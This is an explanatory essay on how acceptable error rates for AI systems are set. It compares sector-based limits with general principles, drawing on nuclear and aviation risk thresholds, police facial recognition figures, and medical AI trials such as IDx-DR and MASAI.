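# Acceptable Error Rates for AI: Set by Sector or by General Principle?

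## What an acceptable error rate is

An acceptable error rate is the share of mistakes that a regulator, company or society will tolerate from a system in return for what it does. Regulators of dangerous technologies used similar limits long before the idea was applied to artificial intelligence (AI). In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". These figures appear in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper on what companies building the most capable AI models could borrow from older industries.

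AI systems now read medical scans, steer cars and screen job applicants, and people disagree about how to limit their mistakes. Some would keep setting limits field by field, while others would derive every limit from one principle. Copying a number from one field to another won't settle the disagreement, because the numbers can measure different things. The aviation figure is a chance of failure per hour, and the nuclear figure is a chance per year. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit has about a 3 in a million chance of such a failure over the year. Neither figure is an error rate in the sense that AI developers use.

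### Counting errors

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong over a stated set of cases. A false positive is a false alarm, such as when the system flags a healthy patient as ill. A false negative is a missed case. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears.

A single error rate adds false alarms and missed cases together, so a useless system can have a low error rate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of the mail reaching an inbox is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is right 90% of the time, but no genuine email arrives. The two kinds of error can also harm people differently. If a program that screens CVs lets through a weak candidate,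 the employer and the applicant waste time on an interview, but if it rejects a strong one, that person loses a chance at a job. The ICO therefore tells organisations to consider how much harm each kind of error does when deciding which to avoid.

The base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the cases examined, affects how useful a system is at a given error rate. Take a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and run it on 10,000 people. If half of them are ill, the test catches 4,750, misses 250 and raises 250 false alarms. If only 1% are ill, it catches 95, misses 5 and raises 495 false alarms. The error rate is 5% both times, but 95% of the alarms are right in the first case and only 16% in the second.

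Police cameras in London come close to a real-life version of this. They compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credited them with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The force counted false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces that year, or about ten, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The British Transport Police then tried the technology at busy stations. They scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no matches, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

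One false alert in 330,000 faces is also 0.0003%, so the two forces had the same false alert rate. But if each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, roughly one alert in a hundred was wrong on London's streets, while the only alert at the stations was wrong. With a single alert, the station result may be partly luck, but a crowd with very few wanted people would produce this pattern. Neither rate includes the wanted people whom the cameras missed.

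The ICO raises two more reasons why the words "over a stated set of cases" matter. First, some tasks have no checkable right answer. Whether a social media post is offensive is a matter of opinion, so an "error" is a disagreement with whoever labelled the test data. Second, populations change, so a system that did well on last year's customers may do worse on this year's.

### From error to harm

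People care about errors mostly because of the damage they do, and between an error and its damage stand two other quantities. The first is exposure: how many times, or for how many hours, people use the system. The other is the share of errors that nobody catches in time. Put together:

harms per year = uses × error rate × share of errors that go uncaught and do damage

Suppose a clinic's AI system reads 2,000 scans a year and gets 5% of them wrong. That is 100 errors, and 10% of them get past the staff and hurt a patient, so the system causes 10 harms a year. Suppose also that people use an online service 10 million times a year and it gets 0.1% of its answers wrong. That is 10,000 errors, and 1% of them hurt somebody, so the service causes 100 harms a year. The service's error rate is one-fiftieth of the clinic's, but it causes ten times as many harms. A regulator who capped error rates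 at 1% everywhere would ban the clinic's system and allow the service.

Under the formula, the service's makers could bring it down to 10 harms by cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. Or they could get the same result by leaving the model unchanged and catching more of its mistakes, so that only 0.1% of them cause harm.

The cameras show the value of catching errors. In a later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in a year. None led to an arrest, and trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. If the harm is a wrongful arrest, the last term of the formula was zero that year. But Big Brother Watch objects to the identity checks themselves, and counting a wrongful check as a harm gives a higher number for the same 12 alerts.

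A patient at the clinic faces a 1 in 200 chance of harm per scan, while a user of the online service faces a 1 in 100,000 chance per use. The patient has far more reason to complain even though the service hurts more people, so the higher total alone does not show that the service is worse. The formula also counts a missed tumour and a wrong train time as one harm each. For this reason, safety regulators work with risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

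The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, explained the idea to the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), using the example of a steeplechaser approaching a high fence. People who call the approach "risky" may not expect the horse to hit the fence, but they mean that the fall would be nasty if it did.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

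Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. HSE's 1988 document gives rough values for Britain: 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend, 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million for lightning. Such a figure means little unless we know whose risk it is. HSE points out that quoting the national average risk of death from hang-gliding, 1 in 20 million, would be meaningless because the relevant risk is the one to people who hang-glide.

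The BBC reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 figures involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair for ten cases. But if a larger sample showed the same imbalance, an error rate averaged over everyone who walked past the cameras would understate the risk to some Londoners and overstate it for others.

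Societal risk is the chance that an activity kills many people in one event. Two activities with the same individual risk can have very different societal risks. Suppose 10,000 people live near a factory, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from its operation in any year, so on average one person dies each year. That average could come from one accident a year with a single victim, or from thousands of years without an accident followed by an explosion that kills everybody.

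According to HSE, people take one accident with many victims more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a disaster disrupts a whole society and raises questions about who was responsible. Regulators therefore plot societal risk separately on an F–N curve, which shows the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people.

The harm formula gives an average, so it does not distinguish between a hundred harms spread over a year and a hundred harms on one afternoon after a bad software update. A back-up copy of a component helps if the first one breaks at random, but it generally does not help against a design fault because, as HSE notes, every copy has the same fault. Similarly, a fault in an AI model that thousands of institutions use could affect all of them at once.

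An acceptable error rate also depends on how much of a risk limit any one system may use. The published UK limits are maximums for all hazards together, as Nicholls (2020) reminded chemical engineers, so a target for a single accident scenario has to be a fraction of the total. An AI system in a hospital would likewise share a patient's total risk limit with every other hazard in the building.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

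Even with a perfect count of harms, someone would still have to decide whether 10 a year at the clinic is too many. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr treated measurement and acceptance as separate steps in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He took the number of deaths from technologies in public use from national accident records. He then inferred what the public was willing to accept, which required assuming that the preferences shown in the historical record would last.

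Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, agreed that such records show how dangerous an activity was, but objected that the records cannot show how dangerous people believed it to be when they accepted it.

Even a risk of known size can be acceptable in one case and not in another. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* compares someone who accepts a danger to earn a fortune with someone who earns the fortune by exposing another person to the same danger. Few people would judge the two risks alike, although they are equally large.

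HSE distinguishes accepting a risk, which means taking it pretty much as it is, from tolerating it, which means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. Much of what people call an "acceptable error rate" for AI is tolerable in HSE's sense, since hardly anyone thinks developers should stop improving a system once it meets the limit.

### A uniform number, a uniform rule or a uniform procedure

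A uniform limit on AI errors could mean the same number everywhere, for example that no system may be wrong more than 1% of the time. It could also mean the same rule for setting the number, for example that developers must reduce errors until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. That rule would give different numbers in different places. Or it could mean the same procedure, which would specify who decides, on what evidence, after hearing from whom, and when they must review the decision.

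British safety regulation distinguishes fairly clearly between a shared approach and shared limits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) extended its nuclear approach to other major industrial risks, but did not apply precisely the same limits to all of them. In its fuller statement, *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE hoped to help regulators decide more consistently. It defined consistency as applying one coherent philosophy in a way that suits each context, rather than uniformity. In 2024, HSE still presented that document as its way of reaching decisions.

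The 2001 document also sorts regulators' rules by their starting point. An equity-based rule starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection, and in practice often becomes a single limit on risk for everyone. A utility-based rule compares the benefit of a precaution with its cost. A technology-based rule requires the best controls available, whatever the circumstances. HSE thought each inadequate as a universal rule. The technology-based rule, for instance, would require furniture factories to install equipment designed to keep medicine factories clinically clean.

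The main positions on AI are these:

- The sector view holds that each field should set its own limits, because harms, benefits and available evidence differ from field to field.
- The cost-of-errors principle sets each limit by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed case, which yields a threshold probability, the probability of a condition above which acting is better than not acting.
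- The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires developers to reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and its usual companion, the societal risk curve, sets limits on accidents with many victims.
- The principle of parity with humans allows an AI system if it does no worse than people doing the same task.
- The frontier proposal adds a separate limit on the likelihood and severity of very large harms from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever field their users work in.

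Each of the three general principles offers a uniform rule, but none would give the clinic and the online service the same permitted error rate, except by coincidence. The frontier proposal comes closest to a uniform number, but that number would limit risk, not errors. Koessler and colleagues sketch a version in which the likelihood of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a fixed number of percentage points. They would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are stated model abilities that trigger extra safeguards, because estimates of such risks are still unreliable.

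Much of the dispute comes from confusing a uniform number with a uniform rule. A one-in-a-billion limit would be absurd for a spam filter, which is a good argument against using the same number in every field. A single rule could still cover every field, because any rule that weighs harm against cost would give a spam filter a loose limit and an aircraft a tight one. A critic who overlooks this might conclude that each field needs its own rule. The opposite mistake is to notice that medicine and aviation both trade safety against cost and then apply one field's figure to the other.

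People can also agree on the number and the rule and still disagree about who had the right to choose them. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set limits for frontier AI, but they want companies to start experimenting with their own limits in the meantime. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to elected and public bodies. It cites Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends once the risk has been quantified. A law requiring a public body to approve every limit would largely meet this objection without settling the number or the rule.

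## The case for setting limits by sector, and how medicine does it

The first argument for setting limits by sector is that some mistakes do much more harm than others. A false alarm from a spam filter loses someone an email, while one from a breast screening programme sends a healthy woman back to hospital for more tests, and she may think she has cancer while she waits. Base rates also vary, so the same test can give mostly correct alarms in a clinic where the disease is common and mostly false ones where it is rare. Some mistakes are also easier to put right. A bank can refund a customer whose payment it blocked, but a patient whose tumour grew for a year before it was found cannot get that time back. The regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks already know these facts about their own fields, and ministers and courts hold them to account when they misjudge. A single AI regulator would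 have to learn all this from scratch, and a hospital might then answer to two authorities for the same scanner.

In March 2023 the UK government made this view official policy in its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It created no AI regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. For example, it said that an online clothes shop that uses a chatbot to sort customer queries should not face the same rules as a clinic that uses a similar one in diagnosis.

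The government also declined to assign a risk level to whole sectors, and promised to look at what each application was likely to do. This makes its position narrower than the phrase "by sector" suggests. A hospital's rota software and its cancer detector belong to the same sector but don't need the same limit, even though the sector regulator is best placed to set both.

Britain still broadly works this way. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the companies that build the most powerful models, but by the start of 2026 it had not introduced a bill to impose them. In October 2025 it proposed "AI Growth Labs", where companies could try out products while regulators temporarily relaxed particular rules. That proposal also starts from the existing sector rules.

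None of the five principles contains a number, so the sector view depends on whether regulators can set sensible ones. Medicine is a good place to check this because doctors have counted missed cases and false alarms for decades.

### A floor for an eye test

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised IDx-DR. It was the first AI system that the agency allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and tells a primary care practice whether a patient has more than a mild form and should see an eye specialist.

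*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind this decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same eyes, and expert readers graded those without seeing the AI's answer. Of the 819 patients with usable results from both the AI and the readers, 198 had the disease, and the system caught 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The researchers adjusted these results statistically, partly because they had recruited extra high-risk patients, and reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

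Designers of trials like IDx-DR's choose a level that the system must demonstrably exceed and a higher level that they expect it to reach. IDx-DR had to exceed 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity, and was expected to reach 85% and 82.5%. Accounts of the trial often mistakenly give the higher pair as the levels it had to exceed. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial gave strong evidence that the system catches more than three-quarters of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%. The whole interval for specificity lay above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

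The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, briefly attributes the higher pair, 85% and 82.5%, to expected enrolment and the regulator's requirements. The published trial paper gives the same reason. Recruitment therefore partly determined the numbers. A company trying to show that its system beats 75% needs fewer patients if it expects the system to score 85% than if it expects 80%.

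The FDA gave two reasons it could tolerate the errors. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening gives a second chance to find a missed case. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see once a year anyway. Neither reason would apply to a system that looked for strokes, where there may be no second chance to find a missed case.

The comparison with existing care also favoured the system. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined patients directly caught only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. But this poor attendance also weakens one of the FDA's reasons, because the agency counted on annual visits to the eye doctor to catch some of the cases the system missed. A patient with a false all-clear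 may be even less likely to go.

A single sensitivity figure also does not show which cases the system misses. IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. A second kind of scan, which can reveal swelling that the photographs miss, brought that group to 51, and the system caught 47 of them. So most of the cases it missed were milder, as a regulator would prefer.

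The figure also depends on what counts as the right answer. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* compared a newer system for the same disease with two reference standards from the same reading centre. The system's sensitivity per eye was 97.3% against one standard and 79.6% against the other, so it would meet an 85% minimum under only the first.

Unreadable pictures raise a similar problem. In the original trial, 33 patients got no result because their images were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. The device's instructions call for an immediate retest or a referral, so a practice that follows them shouldn't miss these patients. But *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that every sensitivity and specificity figure fell when it included patients with missing or unreadable pictures.

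The FDA did not turn the IDx-DR numbers into a general rule. Its regulation for this type of device requires manufacturers to report sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are correct, with confidence intervals, but it sets no minimums. When the agency cleared another company's device for the same task in 2022, the acceptance criteria were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. Those criteria allowed more missed cases than the IDx-DR ones but fewer false alarms.

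In later guidance, the agency also asks for evidence and plans instead of a fixed score. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended that manufacturers report performance for different patient groups, explain how clinicians will use the output, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. Guidance reissued in August 2025 described how a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified updates to a model, provided it states which tests each update must pass. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and widened the range of tools it leaves largely unregulated, provided a clinician can check the basis for each recommendation. A company may therefore face a demanding trial if its AI replaces the clinician's judgement, but may need no FDA review if a clinician can check the AI's advice.

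### A margin for breast screening

Where doctors already do a task well, a regulator can set an AI's error limit by comparing it with them. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equally good, because some uncertainty always remains. Researchers therefore decide in advance how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, an amount called the non-inferiority margin. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of this margin.

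The Swedish MASAI trial did this for mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described the trial's design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

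The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers would accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in that rate, a margin they chose by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload.

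Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Among nearly 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI method narrowly passed, because the upper limit of 1.18 was below the margin of 1.20. For every 100,000 women, the best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval also includes an increase of about 32, and the margin would have allowed about 35.

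Whether 35 is a reasonable allowance depends on what the health service gains. In the first 80,000 women, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters in countries short of breast radiologists. Someone who thinks no saving of staff time justifies an extra late cancer would reject the margin, although the saved time might also prevent harm to other patients. Halving the margin to 10% would have required a trial several times larger.

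MASAI also set an absolute minimum detection rate. After 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues checked that the AI group was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000. It was finding 6.1, against 5.1 in the other group. This minimum offered little protection, since detection could have fallen about 40% below the standard rate and still met it. The relative margin on interval cancers was the stricter test.

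The AI method caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for double reading, and both methods had a specificity of 98.5%. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a concern because the interim analysis found 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue in the AI group, against 38 in the other group.

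The MASAI and IDx-DR trials together are strong evidence against copying sensitivity thresholds from one use to another, even within medicine. Ordinary double reading of mammograms, at 73.8% sensitivity, would fall below the 75% that IDx-DR had to beat, and AI-supported reading would fall short of the 85% target. The two trials' sensitivities aren't strictly comparable, since interval cancers, which are found between screenings, count as misses in MASAI but may have been invisible at the time of screening. In earlier studies, researchers who looked back at the previous mammogram found highly suspicious signs in only about 20–30% of interval cancers.

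The eye test's specificity target would be even worse for breast screening. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have a detectable cancer, whereas 24% of the patients in the eye trial had the disease it tested for. At 82.5% specificity, a screening programme would recall about 174 healthy women out of every 1,000 screened, compared with about 15 at the 98.5% measured in MASAI.

### A convention for chest pain

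Emergency doctors had their own limit before AI. They can't keep everyone with chest pain in hospital, so they send home those whose risk seems low enough. This usually means a risk of about 1% or less of dying or having another serious cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within 30 days. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology used this figure to define low-risk patients in their 2021 chest-pain guideline. The American College of Emergency Physicians accepted 1% to 2% in 2018.

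The 1% limit comes from past performance and professional opinion. Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues, in *Missed Diagnoses of Acute Cardiac Ischemia in the Emergency Department* (2000), found that US hospitals had mistakenly sent home 2.1% of patients who were having heart attacks. In 2013, Than and colleagues published a survey that asked emergency clinicians what risk they would accept after sending a patient home, and later researchers cited it to support the 1% limit. Doctors can also calculate such a limit, called a threshold probability, from the harms of further testing, but the convention is based more on what clinicians felt they could defend.

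A "1% miss rate" can mean two things. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with chest pain, 100 of them will have a serious event, and doctors send 600 people home. A limit of 1% of the people sent home allows six missed events, while a limit of 1% of the events allows one. The first version also depends on the base rate. In a department where only 1% of chest-pain patients will have an event, doctors could send everybody home without examining them and still meet the limit. A regulator applying a 1% limit to an AI triage tool would have to say which version it meant and for which patients.

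### Limits that depend on the people around the system

A regulator can also control harm by requiring close human supervision at first and loosening it as evidence builds up. Utah is doing this with an AI that issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 that the AI, from Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

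Suppose 2% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong. Among the first 100 patients, doctors should stop about two bad prescriptions before anyone uses them. Among the next 400, they would find about eight, but only after the AI had issued them. After that, they would see only the bad prescriptions that fell in the sample. The error rate stays the same throughout, but the share of errors that nobody catches in time rises.

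This makes sense for acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using the wrong one without lasting harm. It would make much less sense for drugs where a single wrong dose can kill. The first stage also covers too few prescriptions to show that a system is very good, though it can expose a bad one. A hundred prescriptions without a mistake would still be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%.

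Human checks help only if people notice the errors. Tajima (2026) tried to quantify this in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a computer simulation of nurses who receive advice from an AI. In the main model, the clinical error rate is the share of cases in which the nurse follows the AI, multiplied by the share in which the AI is wrong. If the AI is 90% accurate, a new nurse with a complex task follows its advice about 94% of the time, so about 9.4% of decisions are wrong.

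Tajima then calculated how accurate the AI must be to keep errors below a given limit. For a 10% limit, it must be at least 89% accurate when it advises new nurses on complex tasks, and 81% accurate when it advises nurses with ten years' experience on simple ones. For a 20% limit, the figures are 78% and 54%. On this model, one accuracy requirement for all nursing software would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

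These figures need a lot of caution. Tajima estimated how people respond to AI accuracy from three experiments in which members of the public used an AI to predict the results of speed dates, not to make nursing decisions. Tajima also assumed the effects of experience and complexity, so it isn't surprising that the model yields different requirements for different nurses and tasks. The accuracy of "current" AI, 50–70%, comes from papers published in 2024, so the verdict that general-purpose AI falls short may well be out of date. The 10% and 20% targets are illustrative, and the model can't determine which target a hospital should choose.

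Tajima's main model assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. A second version, which drops this assumption, is more useful for thinking about limits. In it, experienced nurses doing simple tasks could not get their error rate below 10%, however accurate the AI was, if their own judgement was right 70% of the time or less, because they overrode the AI too often. A limit on the AI's error rate alone would not fix this.

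### Limits inherited from earlier devices

IDx-DR and MASAI are examples of medicine at its most careful, and most medical AI gets far less scrutiny. The FDA clears most devices through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Critics object that the limits on such a device come from the predicate rather than from a judgement about the task.

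*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examines all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The agency cleared 159 of them, or 94.6%, through 510(k). Over a third of the predicates, the existing devices used for comparison, did not use machine learning. Only 29% of the public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, so for most devices an outsider can't see what error rate the FDA accepted. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices up to 2023 and reports that a similar share, 96.7%, took the 510(k) route.

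The match between a device and its predicate can be loose. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes three AI products for intensive care whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence supports only the conclusion that a new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as the old one, so if the old one was unsafe or ineffective, the new one may be too. That paper includes an estimate that about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that has since been recalled.

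Small losses can also add up when each product needs only to be nearly as good as the last. If three generations of screening software each passed a trial with MASAI's 20% margin, and each was compared only with the one before it, then in the worst case the third would allow 73% more interval cancers than the original double reading. Researchers can avoid this by comparing every generation with the original standard, but that gets harder once hospitals have stopped using it.

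Numbers also spread informally, without the reasons that justified them. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of a smartphone eye-screening system, calls 85% and 82.5% the cut-offs that the FDA had mandated for such software, although the agency later cleared AEYE-DS for the same task against different cut-offs.

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested AI systems that look for signs of danger in messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It required 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for a system to work without a doctor, and cited the IDx-DR trial as the basis. But the FDA accepted IDx-DR's misses because retinopathy progresses slowly and patients get screened again. A system at this benchmark could miss one dangerous message in five, and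 a patient who writes in about crushing chest pain may not have time for a second check.

Defenders of the sector view can answer that these are failures to follow it, since they want a regulator to judge the task in front of it and warn against borrowing a limit from another disease. That is a fair reply to the critics' conclusion, but there is still a problem with the claim that existing regulators already know what errors to tolerate. The FDA knows this for some tasks, but for many others it relies on a comparison with an older product and rarely considers patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

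Setting a separate limit for every device would make patients wait longer for useful systems as well as bad ones. The FDA's De Novo route, which IDx-DR went through, is for new kinds of device with no suitable predicate. Almarie and colleagues found that only nine AI devices took this route in 2024, with a median review of 372 days, compared with 151 for 510(k). A regulator could reasonably reserve the slower route for systems that work without a clinician or whose misses do serious harm, and accept a comparison with an older product for the rest.

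## How transport sets its limits

Aviation regulators decided how many accidents they could tolerate, then divided that allowance among the faults that might cause one. They used this method because an aircraft maker can't run a trial to see how often a new airliner crashes, whereas medicine gets many of its limits from trials on patients.

### Where one in a billion comes from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, traces aviation's limit to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

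In theory, Concorde's makers then had to add up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure and show that the total stayed below that figure. This was so laborious that the regulators took a shortcut. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1 million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour

These inputs were rough. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at about four accidents per million hours. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, so on this account the target of one was a fourfold improvement on the existing record. The figure of 100 failures was also an assumption. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total rate.

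The limit applies to each "failure condition" separately. A failure condition is a particular effect on the aircraft, such as losing all pitch control, whatever combination of broken parts produces it. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours altogether. Over that time, a single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, we would expect nine catastrophes.

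The FAA does not expect anything like that, and says the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. It also forbids any design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure. A design can still break this rule when the manufacturer calculates that probability as one in a billion, if experience shows that the failure happens.

The allowance falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity:

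| Worst effect of the failure | Highest allowed probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: an overloaded crew, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

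The FAA's probability limits are approximate. In the two most severe classes of failure, it may accept a calculated probability up to three times the stated figure. A broken entertainment screen has no probability limit because it doesn't affect safety.

Some safety equipment has no probability limit either. The FAA exempts certain failures of evacuation equipment because too many things can lead to an evacuation to calculate its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. So even within one aircraft, the regulator sets a probability limit only where engineers can calculate the probability.

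### Software has no failure rate

Failure probabilities work well for parts that wear out or break at random. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of thousands of pumps. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it will recur whenever the right conditions arise. A back-up copy doesn't protect against a design fault, because it has the same fault.

Engineers can't find every such mistake by testing, because a complex system can be in too many states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which means controlling how a manufacturer specifies, writes and checks the system. The checks get stricter as the possible consequences get worse. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, code whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, while code whose failure would have only minor effects has to meet 26. Meeting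 these objectives does not entitle a manufacturer to claim any particular failure rate. When a manufacturer calculates that an airliner's flight controls meet the one-in-a-billion limit, the calculation leaves out the chance of a mistake in the code.

Machine learning fits neither treatment well. Software engineers normally fix the errors they find, but neural network developers expect their models to get some test images wrong and can measure how many. The measured rate is usually far above one in a billion.

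Suppose a camera system that finds the runway is wrong on one approach in 10,000, which is far too often if each error could cause a crash. A second, independent system that misses only one in 100,000 of those errors would bring the combined rate down to one in a billion approaches. But if the second system also uses a camera, fog that causes an error in the first will often cause one in the second, so engineers can't multiply the two probabilities. The FAA already requires manufacturers to look for common causes like this. These are harder to rule out with learned components, since two networks trained on similar pictures may make the same mistakes.

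### New rules for learned components

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in the aircraft, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to do its job safely without prescribing how it works, but it considers its software guidance inadequate. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft must do. They cannot do this for the thousands of numerical weights inside a neural network. Engineers also usually list each way a component can fail, but they may be unable to identify a network's odd behaviour in advance.

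The FAA works project by project. It agrees with each company on the evidence required, in a document written for that product, and it wants the industry to gain experience on lower-risk aircraft first. The FAA can't approve every version of an AI that keeps learning in flight, so it thinks such systems may need new regulations, possibly with repeated certification.

Research on the hardest cases continues. A US government-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), found continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as collision avoidance. A month later, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) worked through a safety argument for an AI system that aligns aircraft with the runway at DAL A, the strictest level of development assurance.

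The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started from general requirements instead. In November 2025 it proposed its first AI rules, partly in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The rules apply to AI that assists or cooperates with people, and they cover how developers assure a system, how people work with it, and ethics. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to separate areas of aviation.

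EASA grades AI by how much a person remains in charge:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 acts by itself under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time. The agency says this could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

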